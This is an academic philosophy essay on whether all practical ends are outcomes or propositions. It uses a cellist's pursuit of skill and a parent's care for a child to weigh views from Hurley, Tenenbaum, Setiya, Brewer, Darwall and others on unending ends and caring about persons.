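Hurley also thinks that people want things and traits, not only actions. Someone who wants a Harley-Davidson has reasons to interact with it in suitable ways, such as riding it. Someone who wants to have courage has reasons to cultivate and show it. These examples are less persuasive than the promise. The would-be rider presumably wants to own a Harley, or at least to have the use of one, and a person who wants to have courage wants to be courageous. Both seem to be states of the world that the person is trying to bring about.

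### Redescribing every end as an outcome

An outcome theorist can respond to all these cases by describing outcomes in more detail. If the cellist won't break her promise even to prevent two other musicians from breaking theirs, the theorist can say she ranks "I keep my promise now" above "more promises are kept". If she plays for the joy of it, the theorist can include her playing in the outcome. There seems to be no limit to what an outcome can include, so no behaviour or judgement could prove that someone had an end that wasn't an outcome.

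Hurley accepts that such a ranking may be possible and useful, but objects that it needn't explain anything. Even in a moral theory on which only persons have value and nobody has any reason to promote outcomes, we could stipulate that whatever results from the right action counts as the best outcome. According to the theory, people should then bring about the best outcome, but we would have identified that outcome by first working out which action was right.

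In an example that Hurley takes from Elizabeth Anderson, a voter calculates that her ballot has a negligible chance of changing the result and concludes that the slightest inconvenience is reason enough to stay at home. Many people think she should vote anyway, to do her share. We can count "I do my share" as part of the outcome and give it enough value to outweigh the inconvenience. The calculation then favors voting, but only because we chose that value to match the judgment those people had already made.

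This resembles the case of the parliament, where we can construct a ranking of budgets only after the members have voted. Hurley is content for decision theorists to use preferences to represent or predict what people choose, but he objects to the further claim that people choose as they do because they rank states of affairs that way. His criticism therefore still allows utility functions over the cellist's levels of skill to represent her choices, whether or not they also explain them.

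In the review *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, Cummiskey (2026) agrees with much of this. He finds Hurley's case convincing against philosophers who try to turn every moral theory into a ranking of outcomes. He also calls it obviously correct that whoever acts brings it about that she has acted. But he describes Hurley's book as a reply to certain arguments *for* consequentialism, not an argument against it, because Hurley assumes from the start that consequentialism is unacceptable.

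Cummiskey's sharpest criticism concerns Hurley's treatment of Philip Pettit, a consequentialist who thinks people should develop dispositions to be honest, to respect others and to look after their friendships. Hurley classifies the reasons Pettit offers as good reasons of the wrong kind. Cummiskey says this begs the question, since Hurley hasn't said what reasons of the right kind are. Consequentialists since Mill have distinguished what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. They can welcome a cellist who keeps her promise out of respect for her friend, as long as the world goes better when people are like that.

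The criticism is fair as far as ethics is concerned, and it clarifies the question about ends. Pettit's theory is about what justifies a person's dispositions, so someone could accept it and still agree with Hurley that the cellist's end in playing at the wedding is to keep her promise. Cummiskey notes that consequentialism remains viable if we reject the standard account of action. He also suspects that someone could accept the standard account and reject consequentialism for other reasons. If he is right on both counts, we can decide whether all ends are outcomes without first deciding whether outcomes are all that matters morally.

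### What follows for power and skill

Even if Hornsby and Hurley are right that people sometimes intend and pursue acts, it doesn't follow that power or skill is ever an end in the same way. "To play the suite" isn't a sentence, but, unlike "power" or "skill", it leaves little doubt about what counts as success. So whether an end is an act is a separate question from whether it is clear what would achieve it.

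| End | Is it something one can do? | Is it clear what would achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| To play the suite | Yes | Yes |
| That the lecture start on time | No | Yes |
| To get power | Yes | No |
| Power | No | No |

Using the infinitive "to have power" doesn't bring power under Hornsby's account, because having power isn't something one does. Her own connection between intention and knowing how shows this, since a politician can know how to get power and use it, but "he knows how to have power" barely makes sense. Getting power is an act, but its whole point seems to be the state that results. If asked why he is applying for a post, the politician may well answer that he would have more power if he got it. By Hurley's own test, he is then bringing about a state of affairs in the rationalizing sense.

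The arguments about intention and promises don't show that power is an end in its own right. To show that, an objectualist would have to find something the politician does for the sake of power that we can't explain by his wanting either to have more of it or to do some particular thing.

Skill is a more promising candidate. T. M. Scanlon, whom Hurley quotes, lists it among the things people value besides states of affairs. When the cellist practises the shift so that she will play better in June, she is aiming at an outcome. But when she slows down mid-performance to let a phrase breathe, she needn't be trying to become a better player. She is playing as a skilled player would, and skill guides *how* she plays.

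Suppose someone offers her a pill that would take her to level 8 overnight. If she would take it and feel she had got everything she wanted, her end was to have the skill, which a proposition can state as well as it can state any graded end. If she would feel she had lost part of what she wanted, because she also wanted to work at the music and get better by working, then her end includes an activity. That would count against the view that she pursues only her own future level of skill, but we would still need to explain how she can work out what to do next from an activity she never finishes.

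## Reasoning towards an end that is never completed

The cellist wants skill, and she has also entered for a diploma exam in September. She can reason from either end to something she should do this week.

| | The exam | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Her end | "I am to pass the exam in September." | "Skill." |
| What would serve it | "To pass, I have to play a sonata, two studies and all the scales to the required standard." | "Working slowly on my shifts would give me more of it." |
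| What she does | She prepares the sonata, the studies and the scales. | She works slowly on her shifts. |
| What comes next | She passes, and this end gives her nothing further to do. | Her shifts are secure, and her vibrato is now the weakest part of her playing. |

Her reasoning about the exam can stop at two points. Once she has a plan good enough for a pass, she needn't look for anything more to do, and once she has passed, she can forget the plan. Her reasoning about skill has neither stopping point, so when her shifts improve, she goes back to the second line and asks again what would give her more skill.

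Ends that are never completed, such as skill, are awkward for any theory of practical reasoning that relies on the idea of doing enough. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum derives all of instrumental rationality from the principle that an agent takes sufficient means to her ends. Haase (2023) explains in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination* that she therefore shouldn't pursue ends she can't achieve together, because she couldn't take sufficient means to all of them. We can easily say what would be sufficient to pass a test, but no amount of work is sufficient for skill until we say how much skill she is after.

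Candace Vogler's view of action raises the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she analyses an action as a series of steps towards a stopping point. For example, someone chops nuts because she is making a salad, and she stops when the salad is ready.

### Activities with and without an endpoint

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts building with seeing. A man who is building a house has not yet built it, and once he has built it, he is no longer building it. A man who is seeing a house has already seen it, and he can go on seeing it. Aristotle calls building a *kinesis*, or movement, and seeing an *energeia*, or activity. A movement can break off before it is complete. *The Efficacy of the Good* (O'Connell 2018) gives the example of someone who is walking to school but has not walked there. By this test,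 playing the suite is a movement, because if the cellist stops halfway, she was playing the suite but has not played it. Practising is an activity, because she has practised even if she stops after ten minutes.

Kieran Setiya calls the two kinds of activity "telic" and "atelic", from the Greek word for a goal. In *Midlife* (2017), he defines telic activities as those that aim at a final state in which they are finished and so exhausted. Atelic activities have no such state. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes his examples of atelic activities, which include walking, parenting and spending time with friends.

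Setiya wants to explain why people who have achieved a good deal can find their lives empty. He expects to finish the paper he is writing, publish it, and write another. In *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), he argues that this unhappiness arises because our ends can be exhausted, and he recommends valuing atelic ends, which can't be exhausted. He doesn't advise giving up projects. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes his suggestion that people take on a shared project in order to spend time with their friends, instead of the other way round.

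In 1978 Alexander Mourelatos compared this distinction with the one between count and mass nouns. We ask how many times the cellist played the suite, as we ask how many cats she has, but we ask how much she practised, as we ask how much water she drank. Practising can also be added and divided like water. Two stretches of practising make a longer stretch, and half of it is still practising. But playing the first half of the suite isn't playing the suite, and playing it twice isn't playing it once at greater length.

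People can pursue a propositional objective through an atelic activity, and an end like skill through a telic one. The cellist can practise, which has no endpoint, in order to pass the exam, and she can play the suite through to its last bar for the sake of skill. A clause can also state an end that is an activity without an endpoint, such as "that she play every day for as long as she lives". The clause is true or false, but nothing she does in one morning would complete the activity.

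Aristotle counts learning as a movement, because someone who is learning a thing hasn't yet learned it. The cellist's progress therefore consists largely of movements that finish, such as learning the shift and then the trill. But her pursuit of skill has no endpoint, because there is always something else to learn.

### Two ways of being unlimited

In *Politics* I.9, Aristotle remarks that medicine pursues health without limit, and that every art pursues its own end without limit, because each tries to achieve its end as fully as possible. The end does limit the means. A doctor doesn't try to give as much medicine as possible, but as a doctor he has no reason to settle for less health than he could bring about.

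Sebastian Rödl uses "infinite end" differently in *Self-Consciousness* (2007). As O'Connell quotes him, an infinite end manifests itself throughout an action, up to the action's end, and isn't tied to a particular time. It is neither a state nor a movement. O'Connell's examples are health and justice. When a man walks somewhere for his health, or to repay a debt, the walk ends, but he still has health or justice as an end and remains ready to act for its sake when he next has occasion to.

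Aristotle is talking about how much of an end someone pursues, and Rödl about whether she is ever done with it. A completely faithful husband can't become more faithful, but he never finishes being faithful either. Perhaps health can also be perfect, but a person would still have to maintain it. Skill is unlimited in both ways, at least for anyone who will never run out of things to improve.

Rödl thinks that infinite ends connect a person's actions over time. According to Longuenesse's review of the book, he argues that desires can't do this, because they are changing states and practical reasoning needs a more stable order. The cellist's case gives the argument some appeal. She may feel like practising on Monday and not on Thursday, but on Thursday she resumes work on the shift where she left off. But this shows only that a passing inclination can't connect her practice on the two days.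 A desire for skill that lasts for years could, and philosophers who explain action by desires usually mean lasting desires as well as passing ones.

The things we do for an infinite end may not be means to it. *Instrumental Normativity and the Practicable Good* (Mylonaki 2018) examines a view it finds among philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe. On this view, riding a bicycle for the sake of health manifests health, and so it can't also bring the rider closer to health in the way that gathering tools brings someone closer to mending a bicycle. The argument relies on Aristotle's remark that someone who is seeing has already seen. Similarly, the argument goes, someone who is successfully pursuing an infinite end has already achieved it, and so can't get any closer to it.

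If that were right, the cellist would be confused when she reasons that slow work would give her more skill. Mylonaki rejects the view, arguing that people can be nearer to or further from becoming brave, sharing their lives with someone or defending the rights of the oppressed, even while what they do already manifests those ends. The cellist's example supports her case, since slow work on a shift both draws on the skill she has and adds to it. Health is an even harder case for the view, because a man who cycles to recover from pneumonia isn't manifesting health yet, and cycling is plainly a means to it.

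### When enough is enough

If no step completes the pursuit of skill, something else has to explain how the cellist can sensibly stop. O'Connell describes a similar difficulty in the preface to his dissertation. He observes that writing a dissertation looks from the outside like a task with a definite endpoint, but that from the writer's perspective stopping is never justified.

According to Aristotle, wealth has a limit because it serves another end. A household needs property to live well, and beyond a certain amount, more property doesn't help. He thinks people who pile up money without limit have confused this kind of wealth with coin, and he recalls Midas, who starved because everything set before him turned to gold. If the cellist wants skill only so that she can play quartets with her friends, she has enough when she can play their quartets well. But Aristotle limits only the means,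 so if she wants skill for its own sake, his remark about medicine applies, and her pursuit of skill has no limit.

She also has other ends, and her time is limited. Tenenbaum's principle forbids her to pursue ends that she knows she can't achieve together, so if she can't combine six hours of practice with her marriage and her teaching, she has to give something up. Haase objects that the principle doesn't determine what. He follows Hegel, who thought that someone reflecting on all her competing drives would find no standard among them for ranking them. Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, who meets every request with "I would prefer not to", eventually abandons all his ends, which leaves him with no conflicts between them. Haase asks how a theory that is neutral about what people pursue could count that as irrational.

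Tenenbaum answers that an agent can rank her options because an end has an internal structure, which makes some ways of achieving it better than others. This helps in some cases. If the cellist can play better without seeing less of her husband, by practising in the mornings when he is at work, she should. But if playing better means seeing less of him, she can't tell from the structure of each end how much of one is worth how much of the other. The same difficulty arises in comparing the treasurer's power with the personnel director's.

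Another proposal is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. Someone who satisfices sets a level she regards as good enough and takes the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. If the cellist decided that level 7 was good enough, she would replace her pursuit of skill with a propositional objective, at least for the time being.

This is often sensible when going on takes money or time that she could use for something else. But suppose she has reached level 7, and a friend offers her a free lesson on an afternoon when she has nothing else to do. The philosopher Michael Slote has argued that it can be rational to turn down something better simply because one is content with what one has. If he is right, the cellist may be making no mistake by staying at home. But if she sees no point in the lesson at all, it seems that she wanted level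 7 and not skill. Satisficing explains how someone can stop pursuing more skill, but not how she can stop while still having skill as her end.

Tenenbaum explains this better because he distinguishes a pause from an ending. On his view, pursuing a long-term end is an action with gaps in it. As Haase reports, a man can be building a house while he sits on a sofa eating a sandwich. Likewise, the cellist is still pursuing skill when she puts the instrument away at noon. Her pursuit depends on whether she practices enough over the year as a whole, as with someone whose policy is to exercise regularly.

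This also explains how she could go wrong without making an obvious mistake on any particular day. Missing one morning would make no difference that anyone could hear. If she skips Tuesday for this reason, she has the same reason to skip Wednesday, and by the end of the year she may have hardly played. Her preferences on any one morning wouldn't reveal the problem, which is that she hasn't done enough over the year for the end she claims to have. "Enough" is still vague, but three mornings in a year are clearly too few.

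Haase doubts that every lasting end has this structure of active parts and gaps. A person with a strict policy of breaking up fights doesn't have to look for fights or start them to keep the policy going. Sleep isn't an interruption in living well, either. These are good objections for fidelity, justice and happiness, but skill is different, since the cellist does have to create occasions to practise. Tenenbaum's account leaves out the cellist's growth. He says that people act either to complete something, such as a marathon, or to keep something going, such as a run. The cellist could keep her practice going for forty years without improving, and she would not have got what she wanted.

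### From a vague end to a particular choice

Next winter the cellist has six months without concerts. She could study eighteenth-century style on gut strings or develop the big sound she would need for the Romantic concertos. Either would make her more skilled. If she reasons only about what causes what, she can work out how to achieve each result but not which one she should want.

In 1962 Aurel Kolnai argued, against a common reading of Aristotle, that people deliberate about their ends as well as their means. David Wiggins developed a similar idea in the 1970s. Someone who wants a good holiday or an interesting life usually has to work out what would count as one for him, given what he could do, rather than find more information about causes. Philosophers call this specification. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson offers a more exact account. A narrower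 end specifies a wider one if whatever achieves the narrower end also achieves the wider one, and the narrower end adds details such as where, when, how or with whom. On his account, people should choose the specification that fits best with their other ends.

The cellist might specify skill as the skill of a chamber player, who can match another player's tone and lead without drowning anyone out. That fits her friendships and her dislike of travelling, and it gives her a reason to choose gut strings. She can also specify passing the exam as passing it with the Brahms sonata, but then the examiners' rules determine whether that would count as passing, whereas she has no such rules to consult about skill.

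Tenenbaum thinks that most ends that take time are indeterminate at the start. Haase lists three ways an end can be indeterminate, and each applies to the cellist. Her end is vague, since no sharp line separates skilled playing from competent playing. Her first idea of it doesn't exclude everything she would find unacceptable, such as an accuracy that makes every phrase sound the same. And she hasn't decided in advance how good she has to be. She settles these matters by dealing with problems as they come up and by making room for her other ends. According to Tenenbaum, we therefore can't judge whether she is rational by comparing her choices with a complete set of initial preferences.

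On his theory, the cellist's reasoning also starts from an action already in progress and leads to another. Haase thinks this can't be right for building a house, where the reasoning should conclude in a finished house and not in more building. Even if Haase is right, the objection doesn't affect the pursuit of skill, because the cellist has no finished product to reach and her reasoning always concludes in something further to do.

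It is harder to say how specifying an end differs from swapping it for an easier one. Suppose she tries the concertos, finds them exhausting, and decides that true skill lies in the restraint of the older style. Tenenbaum's character Shifter abandons an end whenever pursuing it becomes dangerous. Shifter always takes sufficient means to the ends he still has, and his ends never conflict. Tenenbaum still considers him irrational, because his own weakness of will limits the ends he can pursue. Haase replies that a theory can't support that verdict without an account of which ends are good.

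Richardson's test doesn't clearly show that the cellist is deceiving herself either, because the easier end may fit the rest of her life very well. If she is deceiving herself, the reason more likely has to do with what first drew her to the cello. Perhaps she heard a recording of a concerto and wanted to play like that. A specification that leaves out what she admired in the recording looks like a change of end, though people can also be wrong about what they admired.

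### Finding out what one was after

At twenty, the cellist thought skill was mainly speed and accuracy. When she could finally play the fast movements cleanly, they bored her, and she instead enjoyed spending an afternoon matching her tone to a pianist's. She now says this was what she had wanted all along.

On a purely instrumental view of practical reasoning, she has lost one desire and gained another, but did not reason her way to either change. But Elijah Millgram's *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) argues that by learning what the objects of their desires are really like, people can discover that these are incompatible and that reason requires them to revise their desires. It also treats attention to pleasure as a way of finding out what is worth wanting for its own sake. The cellist's boredom and enjoyment would then be evidence. This evidence could mislead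 her, since she may have been tired during the fast movements, or have enjoyed the pianist's compliments more than the tone. But she can check it by playing with a different pianist or by trying the fast movements again after a night's sleep.

Mylonaki thinks that in such cases the end itself can develop. Her example is Sally, who has had many partners and decides to share her life with Tom. At first this means having no other lovers. As they become closer, it comes to mean bringing the same intimacy into the rest of their life, and later it means accepting how she has changed as a result. Mylonaki thinks that companionship itself deepened as Sally pursued it, and not only Sally's ideas of it. She rejects both the view that Sally had the same end throughout and acted on it in different ways, and the view that Sally had several ends under one name.

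Mylonaki's other example is less convincing. Mark joins protests to defend the rights of the oppressed, and turns to organising when the protests stop working. We can explain this without supposing that his end has grown. A commuter who leaves earlier when the roads are icy still has the same end, which is to be on time. This explanation doesn't fit Sally's case, because being faithful to Tom is still working and has given her a better idea of what there is to want.

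Talbot Brewer has given the most attention to cases like Sally's. In *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), he calls an activity "dialectical" when people take it up with only a partial grasp of what is good about it, and taking part improves their grasp, which in turn changes how they take part. Friendship and good conversation are examples, and the cellist's playing seems to be one too. She played duets because something in them attracted her, she learned to hear tone by playing them, and now she plays them differently.

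Brewer uses such activities to argue that desires are not, in general, attitudes to propositions. If the cellist's desire were such an attitude, there would have to be a proposition for her to try to make true. But she would now say that any proposition she could have stated at twenty, such as that she play the fast movements cleanly, misdescribed what she wanted. Like Hurley, Brewer also denies that she must be playing in order to produce some separate state of affairs. On his view, to desire to do something is to be attracted to what seems good about it, and people can be attracted to a good they only half understand.

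Mylonaki shares Brewer's view that ends needn't be fully determinate, and she quotes his remark that good deliberation "is not the work of an accountant". But Brewer concludes that such activities aren't means to the ends that make them worth choosing. She thinks this follows only if a means has to produce something separate from itself. The duets suggest she is right, since they were the kind of playing the cellist wanted and also made her better at it.

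### Whether a vague or partly unknown proposition would do

A propositionalist can accept nearly all of this and deny that it counts against him. Propositions can be vague, like "he is bald", and people can want a proposition to be true without knowing everything about it. Perhaps the cellist has wanted such a proposition to be true from the beginning.

On the question of when to stop, "that she play well" is no better than a single threshold, because she carries on practising when it is clearly true. "That she play as well as she possibly can" has a different problem. If she wastes March, she may never reach the level she could have reached, and the proposition will be false whatever she does. She would then have nothing to aim at in April, although she obviously still does. The propositionalist does better with the weighted list of threshold propositions, which always leaves her something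 to gain, even after a bad month. Neither the list nor the noun "skill" specifies how much is enough.

A vague proposition also accounts well for next winter's choice. If her end is that she become a more skilled player, studying the older style and building a big sound are two ways of making that true, and she has to choose between them on the basis of her other ends. She would have to do the same if her end were simply skill.

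The serious test is whether a proposition the cellist only partly knows could explain what she learned. Consider a man who wants to taste again the wine his grandfather served at a wedding. He doesn't know which wine it was, and he may try several bottles and reject each as not what he wanted. Still, he wants a definite proposition to be true, because a particular wine was served at the wedding. For the cellist to be like him, something must have already determined, when she was twenty, that she wanted a certain tone and not speed.

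She may already have been disposed to find satisfaction in tone, but she may have been disposed to find it in several other things too. If she had met a brilliant teacher of the concertos instead of the pianist, she might now say, just as sincerely, that she had always wanted a big sound. The two claims can't both be true of the same twenty-year-old, and her dispositions don't favour either. In that case she started with an indeterminate end and made it more determinate, rather than discovering a proposition that had been there all along. A propositionalist can say this too, by treating the original proposition as indeterminate in the same respect, but he then has to give up the comparison with the wine.

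Or she may have wanted to play in whatever way makes playing the cello worthwhile. If there is a fact about what makes it worthwhile, this proposition was definite even when she had no idea what would make it true, and her belief about speed was a mistake. This is the propositionalist's best answer to Brewer, and it shows that an end one only partly understands can still have a proposition as its content. But someone who had never heard a cello could want the same proposition to be true of herself and not know where to begin. The cellist could begin because she had heard playing that struck her as good, and she tried to play like that.

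## Caring about a thing and caring that something is the case

The cellist could start before she could say what she wanted to achieve, because some playing had struck her as good. The parent of a newborn is in a similar position. She doesn't know what will be good for her daughter at fifteen, but she already cares about her. Caring about the child seems different from caring that her fever come down tonight, since the fever may be gone by Thursday and the parent will care about her daughter just as much. But perhaps "caring about the child" is only shorthand for many concerns like the one about the fever.

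### What it is to care about something

Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, treats caring as a way of investing oneself in something. A parent who cares about her daughter identifies with her, so she gains when her daughter does well and loses when her daughter comes to harm. According to Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, Frankfurt thinks that a desire has "no inherent persistence" and may exist only for a moment, whereas anyone who cares about something necessarily thinks of herself as having a future. Frankfurt later added that someone who cares about a person not only wants that person's good but also wants to go on wanting it, and is disposed to keep the desire alive if it begins to fade.

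The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman objects that someone could have all these desires yet feel no distress when the other person suffers. In that case she wouldn't care about him, however carefully she maintained her desire for his good.

Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring gives emotions a larger role. Someone who cares about a child is happy when the child thrives, afraid when she is in danger and relieved when the danger passes. Wonderly (2016), in *On Being Attached*, quotes Jaworska's remark that caring "imbues the object with importance", and this importance supports lasting intentions, plans and policies. Jaworska's account also covers small children, who plainly care about people but don't yet have desires about their own desires.

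Bennett Helm offers an explanation of why such different responses belong to a single attitude. In his example, Mia owns a Ming vase, and she is afraid during an earthquake and relieved when it stops. Both emotions are about the earthquake, but she has them because of the vase, which Helm calls their focus. He thinks rational requirements connect the emotions, so it would be a kind of inconsistency for Mia to fear for the vase and then feel nothing when the danger was over.

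Seidman thinks caring consists of just two dispositions, with no need for special requirements. The first is to attend to the object, and hence to considerations that bear on it. The second is to respond to the reasons those considerations provide. The earthquake gives Mia a reason for fear, and its end gives her a reason for relief. If she keeps the vase in mind and responds to reasons, she will feel fear and then relief. The same two dispositions explain why a parent notices a loose banister and why she turns down a job that would keep her away at weekends.

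On all these accounts, people can care about a child or a vase, but that doesn't yet refute propositionalism. The considerations Seidman's parent responds to, such as that the banister is loose, are propositions, and so are many of the things she wants as a result.

### The argument from changing concerns

The best argument for a real difference between caring about and caring that has three premises.

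1. Caring about a child gives rise to indefinitely many concerns that something be the case.
2. These concerns change as circumstances do, while the caring stays.
3. The parent has these concerns because she cares about the child.

It follows that caring about the child isn't identical with any list of such concerns.

The premises are hard to deny. Nobody could list in advance everything a parent will want to be true of her daughter, because nobody knows what will happen to the girl. When the daughter is four, the parent wants her to stop biting other children, and when she is fifteen, to get home safely from a party. Two parents may also care equally about the same girl but have opposite concerns, one wanting her to take a scholarship abroad and the other wanting her to turn it down.

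A propositionalist could put conditional concerns on the list, such as "that if she is ill, she recover". These needn't change when the girl gets well. But the list would have to cover situations the parent has never imagined, and it is more natural to say that the parent would form a concern if such a situation arose.

That suggests a better reply. Perhaps caring about a child is a disposition to form concerns about her, each with a proposition as its content. The disposition stays while the concerns change, and it can explain them the way being a smoker explains wanting a cigarette now. The argument's conclusion is then true, but the child figures in the parent's concerns only as the subject of these propositions.

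*Five Theses About Caring* defends a stronger conclusion, that caring can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion and appears to be its own kind of psychological state, which some animals share with us. The paper argues by ruling out the alternatives, but propositionalists may still be able to say that caring is a disposition to form many different desires and emotions, since such a disposition isn't itself a belief, a desire or an emotion.

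### Whether caring is one concern, that the child fare well

A simpler reply is that the parent has one general desire, that her daughter fare well. Her other concerns are for things that would contribute to this or be part of it, and they change because what is good for a child changes between the ages of four and fifteen. The general desire stays the same and explains the others, so it has every feature that the argument attributes to caring.

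In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Darwall argues that a person can desire someone's good without caring for her. He draws on John Stuart Mill's explanation that people come to want wealth for its own sake because they associate it with the things it buys. A desire for another person's good could arise in the same way. For example, a courtier whose fortunes rose and fell with his prince's for thirty years might, after retiring, still want the prince to thrive for its own sake, without caring about the prince at all.

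Darwall also points out that an unsatisfied desire explains only part of what a caring person feels. A parent whose daughter is miserable feels sad for her. An unsatisfied desire alone would explain disappointment or frustration, which one can also feel about a cancelled train. Darwall describes the parent's desire as having a direct object, the daughter's good, and an indirect object, the daughter herself, for whose sake the parent wants it.

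We commonly explain the desire by the caring, as when we say that a parent wants her daughter to do well because she cares about her. Darwall thinks we never explain the caring by the desire. "Never" may be too strong, since a stepfather might begin by wanting a child's good out of duty and come to care about her through years of acting on that desire. The desire would then explain how his caring began, but it would still be odd to say that his caring now consists in that desire.

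The propositionalist can answer by adding emotions to the account, so that to care about the girl is to want her to fare well and to be disposed to feel joy, fear and sadness depending on how she fares. This deals with the courtier if he lacks these emotions. But the notion of faring well may cause trouble. Darwall's own theory is that what is good for someone is whatever one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her. If so, to want the girl to fare well is to want her to have what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her, and explaining caring in terms of that desire would be circular.

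One of Darwall's arguments for the theory concerns a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they must be disagreeing about what to want for the novelist's sake. Many philosophers would say instead that welfare comes first and that caring about someone means being sensitive to it, so the charge of circularity will not persuade everyone.

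A parent also wants things for her daughter that don't aim at her welfare. Darwall says that a toddler's refusal to eat broccoli may matter only as a sign that eating it would upset her, but a decision that a competent adult makes for herself has weight of its own, even if she would be better off deciding otherwise. He calls giving her decision this weight respect, and distinguishes it from care. But caring about a grown daughter, in the ordinary sense, includes both respect and care, and the desire that she fare well covers only care.

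#### Grief

Suppose the daughter dies. Her parent still cares about her, and we take the parent's grief as a sign of that. On many views the dead can't fare well or badly, so a desire that she fare well would no longer have anything to aim at. Yet the parent's caring doesn't fade the way a wish to catch a train usually does once the train has gone.

The propositionalist can say that the parent wanted her daughter to have a long and good life. That desire can never be satisfied now, and people can go on wanting what they know is impossible. This explains much of the grief for a child. It is less convincing when a grandmother dies peacefully at ninety-five. Her grandchildren grieve too, although she had the kind of life they wanted for her.

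They presumably also want to be with her. Wonderly would attribute much of their grief to what she calls security-based attachment, which she distinguishes from caring. Someone attached in this way experiences a particular person or thing as something she needs, and feels less secure and less capable without it. Leslie, in one of Wonderly's examples, calls her husband her "rock" and begins to feel ill when they are apart for long. Unlike caring, which is directed at the other person, this kind of attachment is largely about oneself.

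This makes grief an uncertain test of caring. When the philosopher Anaxagoras heard that his son had died, he reportedly said he already knew he had fathered a mortal. The Stoics admired him for it, and Wonderly reads them as opposing attachment, not care. If Anaxagoras could have cared about his son and still responded this way, caring doesn't require the usual kind of grief. If some grief comes from attachment, that grief can't by itself show that the griever's caring was more than a desire for the dead person's good.

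### Replacing a child or a painting

Suppose someone offers to replace a parent's daughter with another child who would be healthier and happier. The parent would refuse in horror. If she wanted only that her child, whoever that might be, fare well, the offer should tempt her.

This is a good argument against that particular proposition, but not against all propositions. The parent may want *this* girl to fare well, and another child's happiness wouldn't make that true. The example shows that the parent's concern is about a particular person rather than anyone who fits a description, but a proposition can also be about a particular person.

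Paintings are a harder case for the view that caring is a desire that something fare well, because it isn't clear that a painting can fare well or badly. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Suppose a woman who owns a Tintoretto could exchange it for a slightly better Picasso. She can sensibly say that she will value the Tintoretto until something better comes along, but Cohen observes that she can't decide to *cherish* it only until then. She might still predict that her cherishing will end at that point. If she makes the exchange happily, she has treated the painting as a mere container for beauty.

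Cohen separates two reasons for refusing such an exchange. A person may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as anyone could cherish the Tintoretto. Or she may value it because of its special relation to her, as she might a chipped bowl that belonged to her mother. A stranger has no reason to share that attitude to the bowl.

Even if the owner's refusal were a mistake, it would still be evidence about her attitude, which is what matters for the comparison between caring about and caring that. People may refuse exchanges like this because they are biased towards whatever they already have, and Cohen concedes that conservatives give up value by refusing.

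Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't care about things merely for the sake of the value in them, but doubts that this rules out replacing them. He imagines someone who values a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and who loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious that she has more to regret than if the dresses had been merely useful. So someone who willingly accepts a replacement didn't necessarily care only about the value. People can also care about a sandcastle or a chalk pavement drawing without wanting to preserve it forever.

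Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve things worth caring about for their own sakes when, and because, preserving them is good for *them*. He is inclined to extend this beyond people. He thinks that chipping pieces off a sculpture is bad for it, and that grinding it up is worse for it. If he is right, we can desire that a painting fare well after all. Those who think that only living or conscious things have a good of their own can use a different proposition as the object of the desire, such as that the painting survive undamaged.

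Someone can refuse any substitute for a thing without caring about it. Wonderly describes Blake, a two-year-old who is inconsolable without his red blanket and rejects a nearly identical one. He needs that blanket, but he may do nothing for its sake. In another of her examples, Olivia is obsessed with her colleague Tim and would accept no other colleague in his place. When she learns that he is applying to a college in another state, she sabotages his application to keep him near her. A parent who cares about her daughter would help her apply, even while dreading the empty house. Olivia and the parent both have an attitude towards a particular person, but only the parent acts for that person's sake.

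### Persons and things as what we value

Elizabeth Anderson argues that we mainly value people, animals and things for their own sakes, and that most states of affairs matter to us only because of the people, animals or things they involve. On her view, it makes sense to want the fever to come down because it makes sense to care about the girl. Velleman reaches a related view by interpreting Kant's claim that a person is an end in himself, which he takes to mean that some things are worth caring about for that person's sake.

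When a parent sits up at night with her sick daughter, she acts for an outcome, that the fever come down. She also acts *for* her daughter, who is an end in a different sense, since a person is not something to achieve. If we ask only which outcome the parent wants, we leave out the person for whom she wants it.

A 1976 example from Michael Stocker shows why this matters. You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You thank him warmly for being such a good friend. He protests that he is only doing his duty, and you gradually realise that he means it literally. You are disappointed that he came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

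Smith and a real friend may want the same proposition to be true, that you are less miserable this afternoon. The propositionalist will say that Smith wants this only as a way of doing his duty, while the friend wants it for its own sake. But Smith could, like the courtier, have come to want you to be cheerful for no further reason. I think his visit would still be a disappointment, because he would be satisfying a wish about you and not acting out of friendship. A propositionalist can reply that Smith lacks other attitudes, such as sadness at your illness and an interest in your company, and may be able to describe friendship as a large enough pattern of such attitudes. Still, the desire to cheer you up is not enough for friendship, even when it is about you in particular and isn't a means to anything else.

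None of this requires the parent or the friend to value having their desires satisfied. In 1996, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg distinguished two interpretations of theories that base value on preferences. On one, the good is having preferences that are satisfied. On the other, it is what people prefer. Suppose that a pill would make the parent want her daughter's fever to continue. If she took it, her desire would be satisfied, but her daughter would still be sick. She has no reason to take it, because she values the girl's recovery, not the satisfaction of her own desires.

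The distinction is sometimes useful against the view that everyone ultimately wants satisfaction, but it doesn't favour objectualism. The parent's preference is still for a state of affairs, that the child's fever come down. To conclude that she cares about the child, we need the further thought that she wants this for the child's sake.

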